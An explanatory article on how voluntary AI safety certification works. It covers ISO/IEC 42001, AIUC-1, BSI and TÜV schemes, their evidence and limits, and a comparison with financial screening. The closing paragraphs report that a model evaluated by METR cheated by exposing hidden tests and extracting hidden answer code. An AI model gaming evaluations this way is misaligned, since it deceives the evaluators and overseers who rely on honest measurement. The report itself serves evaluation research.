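# How voluntary third-party certification of AI safety claims earns and loses credibility

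## What voluntary AI safety certification is and who takes part

Voluntary AI safety certification lets a company that builds or deploys AI back up its safety claims. The company (the applicant) chooses to ask an outside body (the certifier) to examine it against written criteria; no law requires it to apply. If the applicant meets the criteria, the certifier issues a certificate, which is a written statement that a named organisation, product or model meets them. The applicant then shows buyers and the public either the certificate or a label, which is a short sign of it such as a mark, seal or badge.

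Most of the vocabulary comes from older industries. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the terms and divides the work into steps. An assessor chooses what to examine and then establishes the facts by testing, inspection or audit. Someone reviews the findings and decides whether they show that the applicant meets the requirements. If they do, the certifier issues a statement and later repeats parts of the examination to keep it valid, which is called surveillance. The certifier can also suspend or withdraw the statement. The statement conveys assurance, but ISO/IEC add that it does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

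### One certificate and the parties to it

In January 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work (Anthropic, 2025).

ISO and IEC wrote the criteria, so they come closest to being the scheme owner, the body that writes the criteria and owns the label, but their role is limited. ISO certifies nobody and does not let anyone use its logo for certification, so a company that wants a mark has to ask its certifier for one. ISO presumably wants companies everywhere to adopt its standards, but it sees little of any single examination, and it refers complaints about a certificate to the body that issued it. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) has called the phrase "ISO certificate" a small misrepresentation, because the company holds another body's certificate that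 its system conforms to an ISO standard.

That other body was Schellman Compliance, an American audit firm. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage ISO/IEC 42001 audit in which auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then check how it operates in practice. The certificate lasts three years. A certifier sees more than any other outsider, though the applicant chooses much of what it sees. The certifier's interest in earning fees from applicants can conflict with its need for readers to keep believing its certificates.

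The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditor, has accredited Schellman. Accreditation is formal recognition, by a higher body, that a certifier is competent and independent. When ANAB accredited another firm, Sensiba, for the same standard, it examined that firm's certification policies, its procedures and how well it carried them out. Because an accreditor assesses the certifier rather than the AI, ANAB's recognition of Schellman is not a judgement about Claude. Accreditation is also optional. ISO advises buyers to check for it, but says that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

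Anthropic, the applicant, knows the most about its own AI work and has the most to gain from the certificate. It said the certificate gave "independent validation" of its framework for identifying and reducing AI risks, and it hoped to assure the public of its commitment to AI safety. The certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which a company runs its AI work. Anthropic lists rigorous testing as part of that system, but an auditor can confirm that a company has a testing process and follows it without running its own tests on the model.

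The reader, who may be a corporate buyer, an investor or a member of the public, wants to know whether to rely on the product but sees the least information. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows the name of the standard, a general description of it and a date in October 2025, but not the certifier or the scope. A reader who wants those has to look elsewhere. Anthropic said in its announcement that the certificate was available on its Trust Center, and on a help page it invites readers to request copies of its compliance documents. Schellman keeps a directory where anyone can check whether a client's certificate is still valid.

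A certificate's scope statement specifies which entity, product, version and period it covers. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained in November 2024 covered four services, Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, so customers can't use it to judge any other AWS service.

Other schemes divide the roles differently. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision), belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works in insurance for such agents. Under an arrangement announced in February 2026, the Underwriting Company runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers audit evidence and reports on it (Schellman, 2026). The scheme's owner is therefore also its certifier. Schellman's announcement describes its own role as "accredited" in the headline and "authorized"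 in the text, but mentions ANAB only in connection with ISO/IEC 42001. A hurried reader could easily assume that AIUC-1 has outside supervision, which the announcement does not claim. Applicants' publicity blurs the roles further. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit firms, told buyers that Schellman had "conducted" its AIUC-1 certification and that the result validates that its agents "operate safely" in demanding client work.

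### Declarations, customer reviews and outside certificates

ISO/IEC classify assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines itself, and any statement it then issues is called a declaration. An assessment by a consultant the provider controls is also first-party. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, typically a customer checking a supplier. This category also includes regulators that protect consumers. A third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Only third-party assessment can lead to certification as ISO/IEC define it.

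First-party declarations, second-party reviews and third-party certification all exist in AI. A developer that publishes a document on its model's limitations and test results is making a declaration. A bank that sends the developer a long questionnaire before signing a contract is carrying out a second-party review. The bank may learn more than it would from any certificate, but the next customer has to start again. In its announcement, Schellman presents certification as relief from these one-off risk assessments, which slow down purchasing.

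*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses "self-certification" for cases in which applicants certify themselves. The researchers rated this the easiest option to set up for AI systems, but poor on accuracy because of the conflict of interest. They rated outside certification of systems as more accurate. These ratings are their own judgements, based on management research and seven early programmes. They also note that audits and legal liability can partly fix the problems with self-certification, although liability works badly where the first failure could be catastrophic.

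Certification can also be mandatory. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing and thought it impractical for AI systems in general. Some commenters, including OpenAI, favoured licences for the most capable future models, while others warned that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for systems that it classes as high-risk. Voluntary certification has no such legal backing, but buyers can press suppliers to get certified. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. No statute imposed it, but many suppliers were left with no real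 choice once large customers began to demand independent security attestation.

"Audited", "tested" and "certified" mean different things, though people use them interchangeably. An auditor gathers information and judges how far an organisation meets set requirements. The audit report can run to many pages and contain reservations. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes certification as often following an audit. An evaluation tests what an AI system does or can do and produces a measurement, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refused. A score of 94% becomes a pass or a fail only when somebody sets a threshold and gives a reason for it. A certificate adds the threshold and the decision but usually leaves out the detail. This makes it quick to read, but two applicants with very different audit reports can hold identical certificates.

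### Why buyers would want a label at all

The economic argument for labels goes back to George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"*, about markets where sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers do not. Notes on the article at adambrown.info illustrate his used-car example with numbers. A good car is worth $2,400 to a buyer and a bad one, a lemon, $1,200. Half the cars are lemons and buyers cannot tell which, so they offer the average, $1,800. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Only lemons remain, and the price falls to between $1,000 and $1,200. Good cars go unsold even though some people would gladly pay for them. The notes list certification as one remedy, along with warranties and brand names.

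Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply the argument to AI. A company that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing describes its product in the same language as one that pays for neither. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, so they discount every claim equally, and the careful company earns no premium. The paper argues that publishing more does not solve this, because readers cannot verify the disclosures, and a developer that documents its system's weaknesses exposes them to competitors and opposing lawyers, while a silent rival avoids that risk. It cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, while 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is evidence that investors struggle to judge AI companies, but the claim that buyers discount all safety claims alike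 remains an inference from the theory, made in a paper written to argue for certification.

The comparison with cars is also imperfect because the owner of a lemon knows the car is bad, while an AI developer may mistakenly believe its system is safe. The certifier then has to discover a problem that nobody yet knows about, which is harder than getting a seller to disclose a known one.

To repair such a market, a label must be harder for unsafe applicants to get than for safe ones, and readers must know what it means. The car market shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose that owners of good cars won't sell for less than $2,000, that every owner applies, and that a certifier passes all the good cars and a fraction *f* of the lemons. Good cars then make up 1/(1 + *f*) of the certified ones, and a buyer who knows *f* will offer 1,200 + 1,200/(1 + *f*) dollars. When *f* is one tenth,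 the offer is about $2,290 and the good cars sell. The offer falls to $2,000 when *f* reaches one half. If the certifier passes more than half the lemons, the owners of good cars won't sell, just as they wouldn't without certification.

If buyers believe *f* is one tenth when it is really nine tenths, they pay about $2,290 for any certified car, and most of the lemons sell at nearly double their worth. Buyers who misread a weak label can end up worse off than they would be with no label, because without one they would have been suspicious. Buyers who have never heard of the label still offer $1,800.

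Each passed lemon in this example is a false pass, a certificate granted to an applicant that does not meet the criteria. Cihon and colleagues distinguish this from a failure that careful examination cannot fix, in which applicants honestly meet criteria that have little to do with the scheme's purpose. For example, an unsafe developer could meet every requirement of a standard on record-keeping. The label is harder for unsafe applicants to get only if the examination catches those who fall short and the criteria are ones that unsafe developers tend to fail or would find expensive to meet. If neither holds, the label may lead to adverse selection, in which the applicants with the most to hide are the ones most drawn to it.

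Cihon and colleagues find some encouraging evidence outside AI. Studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with those practices performed better. This correlation is weak evidence that certification changes how companies behave, but it is nearly enough for a buyer who only wants to tell companies apart.

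The Certification Working Group, a group of experts brought together by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute and two partner organisations, warned in *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. Anthropic's and AWS's certificates are for management systems.

### How the idea reached AI

Product safety marks long predate AI safety certification. Underwriters Laboratories certifies products for electrical and fire safety, and many goods sold in the European Union must carry the CE mark, sometimes based on the maker's own declaration. Later schemes, such as privacy seals on websites and SOC 2 for data security, moved from physical hazards to qualities that a buyer can hardly inspect.

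Proposals for AI followed in the late 2010s. In 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, suggested a "Turing Certification" for developers and their low-risk systems, modelled partly on the Fairtrade label. It never came into force. The engineering association IEEE began to develop a quality mark, the European Commission proposed labels for low-risk systems, and a group of Danish business and consumer organisations planned a label for data security and ethics. A single body, funded by certification fees, would set the Danish label's criteria, review applications and carry out limited audits. Malta's government opened a scheme for AI systems in the summer of 2020, but nobody had applied to it when Cihon and colleagues reviewed the field in May 2021.

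In spring 2024, the US agency NTIA's *Market Development* cited ENERGY STAR, the government's label for energy-efficient appliances, and LEED, a rating for green buildings, as evidence that voluntary labels can change what people buy. It also relayed a warning that new schemes struggle to gain legitimacy, and agreed with 23 state attorneys general that certifiers must be open about how they evaluate. The ENERGY STAR comparison is generous to AI certification, because engineers know how to measure energy use. The Toronto group, which had begun its work in 2021, reported the same spring that AI certification was "almost ready but not running yet". It found that certifiers would not invest without customers and that customers were not asking for certification, so it wanted governments to create demand through their own purchasing. It also thought that governments had to decide what certification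 was for, because the draft standards described how organisations should make decisions about AI but left open whether the aim was safety, efficiency or profit.

Certification has since become available. AWS and Anthropic obtained their certificates within a year of those reports, and by March 2026 BSI (2026), the British standards and certification body, held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch accreditors. Demand is harder to judge. Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten instruments of AI governance in July 2026 and gave ISO/IEC 42001 the lowest possible mark, "None", for its value as a signal to the market. They want a new kind of scheme, which gives them a reason to mark down existing ones, and AWS and Anthropic had by then been advertising their certificates for well over a year.

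## Deciding what the certificate claims

The designer of a scheme must first decide what a certificate will claim. For example, an imaginary company called Tarn sells an AI customer service agent to online shops. The agent answers shoppers' questions, looks up their orders and pays refunds. A certifier could examine how Tarn manages its AI work, how the agent behaves in tests, or what happens to the shoppers who use it. These examinations support claims about procedures, behaviour and outcomes respectively, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

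For a claim about procedures, the certifier reads policies, risk assessments and records, then checks whether staff follow the procedures. One examination can cover every product, and the certifier need not repeat it each time Tarn updates the agent, which keeps the cost down. But good procedures do not prove that the agent works. Tarn might assess the risk of wrongful refunds, record a decision to accept it and review that decision every quarter, and the agent could still grant a refund to anyone who repeats a request.

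Testing a claim about behaviour requires access to the agent itself, a set of test inputs and a threshold for passing. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), from Singapore's government-backed testing programme, describes tests of a chatbot that answered questions about road rules from a reference document. Testers began with automatically generated questions that the document covered, and scored the answers for accuracy and correct citation. They then asked about matters that the document covered partly or not at all, looking for invented facts, needless refusals and inconsistency. Finally, they attacked the chatbot with hostile prompts, some of which they had developed on other models. Somebody has to build almost all of this for the particular application and run it again when the application changes. The results don't show how the chatbot handles questions that nobody tried or what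 people do with its answers.

Evidence of outcomes comes from real use. For Tarn's agent it would include refunds wrongly paid or refused, leaked personal data and money that shoppers lost, ideally compared with what would have happened without the agent. The certifier needs time, a comparison group and records that belong to the shops rather than to Tarn. Good results don't show that the next version will do as well. A less demanding substitute is field testing, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as observing human testers who use an application in realistic settings. It can reveal problems before real customers meet them, although testers aren't risking their own money.

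Certificates for the same kind of object can rest on different kinds of evidence. Nemko's *AI Trust Mark* (2025) describes a product mark that certifies the "process framework" around a product. The mark initially excluded direct tests of the AI model for bias, performance or explainability. People who see a mark on a product will naturally assume that the certifier tested the product.

A scheme can also certify a single claim. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* offers product certification against UL 3115, its own document on the safety of AI-based products, and separately verifies marketing claims about reproducibility, data privacy and model transparency. A narrow claim is easier to check and to report accurately, but the applicant chooses it and has an incentive to choose one it expects to pass.

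### Certifying how a company manages its AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main standard for procedures. According to CEPA, a policy think tank, it requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. None of these requirements sets a maximum error rate for a model. CEPA says certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

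An auditor can refuse the certificate because a required process is missing or because staff ignore it, but not because of a poor safety record alone. If a company never noticed its agent's wrongful refunds, or noticed and did nothing, the auditor can refuse because it failed to monitor performance or respond to problems. According to a study guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), the three-year certificate involves follow-up audits at about 12 and 24 months, each covering part of the management system, with special attention to AI systems added since the main audit. Tarn could therefore replace the model inside its agent and wait most of a year before an auditor looked at how it had managed the change.

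CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders, and notes that the certificates of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover parts of their AI operations. It calls the standard the first global trust mark for AI. Yet a certificate that two of these companies both hold doesn't help a buyer choose between them. CEPA also expects small vendors to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors, at least where they need European certification as well. The absence of a certificate may therefore reflect a vendor's size more than its safety.

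### Certifying one agent

An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular AI agent. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, lists six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. In *What is AIUC-1*, ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, counts 51 requirements under these principles and says the detailed controls depend on what each agent can do. Two certified agents may therefore have met different controls.

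Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes the certification process. The company chooses which agent to certify. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns the scheme, looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and works with the company to close them. AIUC then uses test scenarios to try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or obey instructions hidden in the material it reads. An audit of the evidence follows. Schellman says most companies take four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells a certified customer-service agent, says four to ten. Fin adds that the certificate lasts 12 months and that keeping it requires new technical tests at least every three months.

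Since companies can fix weaknesses before the main tests, most of those refused a certificate should be ones that cannot or will not fix them. This is sensible if the aim is safer agents, but it also means that a certificate doesn't show how much a company had to fix.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, explains how the controls would apply to an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The company responsible for the agent shows that it has configured the agent to use only approved tools, limits the number or value of transactions, and records every tool call. Requiring a person to approve sensitive actions is optional. A tester then tries to provoke unauthorised actions and access to restricted data. Finally, a report records the pass criteria, the findings, any repairs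 and retests, and the remaining risk.

This is much closer to what a shop wants to know than an audit of Tarn's policies. But some AIUC-1 requirements are themselves about procedures. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces control D002, which requires the company to have outside experts test for hallucinations (invented facts) at least every three months. The required evidence is a report on the risks tested, the method and the findings, along with a record of repairs. D002 sets no maximum rate, so on a literal reading, an agent that invents something in one conversation out of twelve could satisfy it, provided that outsiders measured the rate each quarter and the company tracked its repairs. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists similar requirements for harmful and out-of-scope answers, under which the company must appoint third parties to evaluate the agent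 every three months. AIUC may apply stricter limits in its own tests, and it told the Financial Stability Board in its reply that reports should record acceptance criteria. Without those criteria, a buyer knows that somebody tested the agent but not what result counted as acceptable.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises two further problems in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. A vendor can satisfy some controls under safety and society with documents alone. AIUC-1 also does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. Tarn could submit the version that only answers questions and leave out the one that pays refunds, and the certificate would be accurate but of no use to a shop worried about refunds.

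### Tests without a mark, and a mark for several claims

On 14 October 2026 BSI announced three more AI services. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what the customer receives from each.

BSI's AI Risk Management Assessment covers one product, model, module or system. BSI judges how well the company identifies, controls and manages its risks, using the US standards institute's AI Risk Management Framework and the international guidance standard ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to use the BSI Mark of Trust label.

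BSI's performance assessment for large language models tests a finished application, such as a chatbot or a summarising tool, with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards in place. The tests can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality. The customer receives an evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement, but no mark. The service page, BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, invites customers to "prove" that their model "can be trusted", but measuring a model's error rate does not prove that.

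The third service covers high-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, under the EU's AI Act. Systems that pass the assessment are meant to receive a formal EU certificate. For now the service is a pilot that helps companies prepare, because BSI is not yet a notified body, an organisation designated to assess products under EU law.

Of the two voluntary services, the one based on behaviour tests produces a report, while the one that covers risk management awards a mark. This is defensible, because a report can present mixed scores, whereas a mark needs a pass line, and nobody has agreed on one for chatbots in general. But buyers see marks more often than they read reports, so the more visible result is the one that gives less direct evidence of how a product behaves.

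BSI also uses the same mark for other claims. Its older AI Performance assessment checks a manufacturer's claims about performance, bias and robustness, and successful applicants may use the Mark of Trust. The facial-recognition company Corsight received one, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*. The governance module in BSI's *AI Foundation Framework* (2026) also leads to the Mark of Trust, but for this one the customer takes three to four hours of training and assesses itself, and BSI then verifies eight controls. Corsight's version carries the words "AI Performance", which helps a careful reader, but someone who recognises only the mark cannot tell a tested face-recognition system from a verified self-assessment of governance.

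Service names are no better a guide. BSI's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists the risk management service under "Assessment", although that service ends in a certificate, and lists the AI Performance assessment under "Get Certified".

| Scheme | Object | Criteria | Tests | Validity | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | Responsibility, risk assessment, documentation, monitoring, response to problems | Audit of documents and practice; the auditor need not test the model | Three years, with follow-up audits | A required process is missing, or staff do not follow it |
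| AIUC-1 | One AI agent, with the tools and data in scope | 51 requirements under six principles | Adversarial scenarios, at least quarterly | 12 months | Gaps that the company does not close |
| BSI risk management assessment | One product, model, module or system | US AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | Technical assessment of how the company controls risks | None given on BSI's service page | Poorly identified or controlled risks |
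| BSI performance assessment for language models | One finished application | Correctness, consistency, relevance, toxicity, summary quality | Technical tests of outputs | None; a report on the tests | None; poor results go into the report |
| BSI biometric assessment (pilot) | One high-risk biometric system | EU AI Act | Review of documents and quality system and, where applicable, models and data | No formal certificate during the pilot | Failure to meet the Act, once BSI can certify |

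### Grading the claim by the evidence

A scheme can offer several certificates that make different claims. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* describes three from the TÜV organisations, Germany's long-established technical inspection bodies. The AI Core Check covers central quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. For AI Risk Coverage, assessors study the risks of a particular use and check, in documents and on site, how the provider limits them. AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected inputs. Applicants can choose any of the three separately. The TÜV organisations piloted the programme with a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care-advice service, and plan to open it for regular use in 2027. An earlier release, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen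 entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, gave the launch date as the end of 2026.

The grading lets a small company start with a cheaper certificate, and an informed buyer can see from the grade how thorough the assessment was. But the certificates share a name, and if customers remember only that a product "has a TÜV certificate", a company has little reason to pay for the tests.

Governments also support voluntary schemes that do not cover the most dangerous uses. CEPA reports that Singapore still favours voluntary governance and testing over binding rules. In November 2025 Germany's national initiative MISSION KI presented a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal, both for systems below the high-risk threshold, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). In July 2026 the German Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated to BSI, but unrelated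 to the British body) published a draft audit framework for AI. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the framework addresses both providers and operators and was open for comment until the end of August.

Designers will soon have some common guidance from *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (DIN, 2026), a draft international standard on how to develop conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Comments on the draft are due by 3 November 2026.

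### What Tarn may truthfully say

Suppose that Tarn now holds both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate. The first dates from March 2026 and covers the development and operation of its customer-service products. The strongest true sentence it supports is something like this:

> In March 2026 an accredited certifier found that Tarn's system for managing the development and operation of its customer-service AI met ISO/IEC 42001.

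The certifier examined Tarn's management rather than the agent, and the standard has no pass mark for safety, so the common claim "Tarn's agent is ISO-certified as safe" would be an overstatement. The auditor confirmed that Tarn assesses risks and acts on them, but may have followed up other risks and never looked at refunds. It would therefore be a subtler mistake to claim that the auditor independently confirmed Tarn's controls on refunds.

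The AIUC-1 certificate supports a more specific sentence:

> In June 2026 AIUC certified version 4 of Tarn's agent under AIUC-1, after adversarial tests and an outside audit of its controls. The certification also covers the agent's order-lookup and refund tools.

If Tarn has passed its September retest, it can add the date to its claim. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence of retesting, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Whether the claim is true also depends on the agent's version and tools. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing only the underlying model cannot establish whether a deployment has adequate controls. It said a review's conclusion should identify the system, the limits within which it may operate, the findings, the remaining risks and the changes that would call for a new assessment. The statement "Tarn's agent is AIUC-1 certified"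 omits all these details.

The usual overstatement here would be that the agent is safe, or that nobody can trick it into paying a refund. Certifiers sometimes encourage such claims. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, an advertisement for its audits under the scheme, says that certification helps companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC's own account is more careful. In its refund example, the institution that uses the agent, not the assessor, decides whether the risk is acceptable. That seems right, since the acceptable level of risk depends on the institution. A shop that sells phone cases and caps refunds at £20 can tolerate mistakes that a jeweller could not.

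Zeltser considers the picture of a vendor's governance incomplete unless the vendor holds both certificates, and Schellman, which sells audits for both, calls them complementary. A shop would learn from the two together that Tarn manages its AI work in an orderly way and that its agent withstood a set of attacks. Neither certificate would entitle Tarn to claim that shoppers rarely lose money by using the agent.

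### The dispute over certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that certificates should support claims of that last kind. Their paper, published by the Digital Trust Council, separates "responsible AI", meaning good internal practice, from "trustworthy AI", meaning effects on people that outsiders can verify. They also consider benchmark scores and refusal rates insufficient, because a system can score well in controlled tests and still do slow, cumulative harm once people rely on it at work. They scored ten governance instruments on impact, rating eight "Partial" and two, including ISO/IEC 42001, "None". They argue that a system could meet ISO/IEC 42001, pass the EU's high-risk assessment and follow the US framework, and still do its users no measurable good.

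They also want certificates at the higher levels to show benefits, such as better access to a service, as well as the absence of harm. Benefit is a separate claim, and the designer of a safety certificate can leave it out. A shop can judge for itself whether Tarn's agent saves money or pleases customers. It is far less able to find out whether the agent leaks addresses, so outside certification adds more there.

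In response to the objection that companies lack the means to measure outcomes, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that leading AI developers already produce much of the evidence: evaluations before release, monitoring logs, results of adversarial tests, governance documents and incident records. A certifier, they say, would only have to standardise and verify it. They propose several levels of certification. The lowest would rely on evidence that responsible companies already have, and the higher levels would require more evidence of outcomes. But most of the items on their list show procedures or tested behaviour. Monitoring logs and incident records come closer to showing outcomes, but a log shows only that Tarn's agent refused a refund, not whether the shopper deserved one. The lowest level would therefore look much like the certificates they criticise. They also concede that no mature,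 widely adopted set of measures for benefit exists.

The size of the difficulty depends on how common the harm is. Suppose Tarn's agent handles 20,000 conversations a month and gives a harmful answer in about 1% of them. Reviewers who checked a random sample of 9,500 conversations could estimate that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The agent handles that many in about two weeks, so the evidence is quick to collect, although somebody has to pay for the reviewing.

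Claims about rare harms are harder to support. Suppose the scheme were to certify that the agent exposes a shopper's personal data in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no exposure in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so the certifier would need about 300,000 conversations without an exposure to support the claim with 95% confidence. At Tarn's volume, that would take 15 months, longer than an AIUC-1 certificate lasts. One exposure during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 conversations, or nearly two years. Tarn would probably have replaced the model by then, and evidence about the old one would count for less.

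Showing that the agent caused an improvement adds to the delay. Suppose that shops wrongly refused 2% of refund requests before they adopted the agent and 1.5% afterwards. The agent may have caused the drop, or the shops may have loosened their refund policy in the same month. A fair comparison would assign shoppers at random to the agent or the old service. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it would need about 10,800 refund requests in each group. If one conversation in ten concerns a refund, that would take almost 11 months, during which half the shoppers would still get the old service.

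The reply that outcomes are slow to appear and hard to attribute is therefore strong for rare harms but weak for common ones. It also exposes a tension in the paper, where certification is meant to give buyers reliable signals before harm accumulates, but a new product has no outcomes to certify. For a rare but severe harm, the first clear outcome may be the disaster the certificate was supposed to prevent.

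A designer can still use outcomes where they are informative. Tarn's first certificate could rest on its procedures and on tests of the agent, and be worded accordingly. Renewal could require Tarn to let the certifier sample real conversations and publish the rates of common errors, such as wrongly refused refunds. This is similar in spirit to the levels Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose, but requires outcome evidence only once it exists. For data leaks and other rare, severe harms, the renewed certificate should still claim only that specified controls are in place at Tarn and that they held when somebody attacked them.

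## Testing an AI system compared with screening a company's finances

Financial screening means checking a company or fund against stated thresholds, using its reported accounts or ratings based on them. Islamic equity indices are a good example because their rules are public and mostly arithmetic. These indices list shares for investors who follow Islamic law, which forbids interest and any profit from alcohol, pork or gambling. Most large companies borrow at interest or earn some on their cash, so the index providers allow small amounts, up to set caps.

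### A screen that anyone can repeat

S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Shariah Indices Methodology* first excludes companies in alcohol, gambling, pork, tobacco, conventional finance and some other businesses. The remaining companies must pass tests on their accounts. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Shariah Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026) gives two caps that took effect on 21 September 2026. A company's debt must be below 30% of its average market value over 36 months, and so must the total of its cash, deposits and interest-bearing securities. Another S&P Dow Jones Indices rule caps income from forbidden sources at 5%. An older rulebook, S&P Indices' *S&P/OIC COMCEC 50 Shariah Methodology*, gives the formula for this test as impermissible income other than interest, divided by revenue.

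Suppose that an imaginary company called Orrin makes furniture and sells wine in its showroom restaurants.

| Test | Orrin's figures | Result | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ÷ average market value | $540m ÷ $2,000m | 27% | under 30% |
| Cash, deposits and interest-bearing securities ÷ average market value | $460m ÷ $2,000m | 23% | under 30% |
| Impermissible income other than interest ÷ revenue | $27m ÷ $900m | 3% | under 5% |

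Orrin passes. Anyone with its accounts and share price can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, without visiting Orrin or asking its permission. Only a few decisions require judgement. Somebody had to decide that wine sold in a furniture shop counts as impermissible income, and the provider decides case by case whether a company follows Islamic principles so thoroughly that the ratios need not apply.

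Orrin would fail a rival screen from MSCI, which counts interest as impermissible income (MSCI, 2024). If Orrin earned $20m of interest, its ratio under MSCI's formula would be $47m divided by $920m, or 5.1%. *From Binary Screens to Continuous Compliance* (Qadi, Sharma and Medda, 2025) gives the limit as 5%. It compares six leading rulebooks and finds that a company can pass one and fail another on identical accounts. But a reader can trace Orrin's two results to a single term in a formula and then decide which formula to prefer.

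A repeatable screen can still have the wrong threshold. S&P dropped its cash test in 2023 and restored it in 2026, when it also lowered the debt cap from 33% to 30%. Of the 21,299 companies it screens, the number that passed fell from 11,661 to 9,809, although their accounts hadn't changed. Qadi and colleagues also scored American companies from 0 to 1 on how comfortably they met the six rulebooks. Companies that became eligible through the 2023 change averaged 0.18 but carried the same label as those that passed both before and after it, which averaged 0.81.

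The financial screen is repeatable because company accounts use an agreed unit, exist before the examiner arrives, describe a period that is over, come with a convention for ignoring small errors, and don't change when somebody reads them. AI evaluation lacks each of these properties to some degree.

### An agreed unit of measurement

Accounting rules define debt, so the term means the same thing for Orrin as for its competitors. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) reports that in the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent non-profit, writes the accounting principles, and the securities regulator recognises them as authoritative.

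AI evaluators often have to define the measure themselves. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that she has to help every client define what "good" means for its system. Shea Brown, head of the assurance firm BABL AI, says in the same article that numbers are hard to compare across firms when each devises its own tests.

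METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, developed the time horizon, one of the more serious attempts at a common unit. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Hours are easy to understand, but someone has to work out how long each task takes a person. METR's current set of software tasks includes 31 that take eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

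In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. The model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests in one task and extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer in another. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

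When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, its standard method, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

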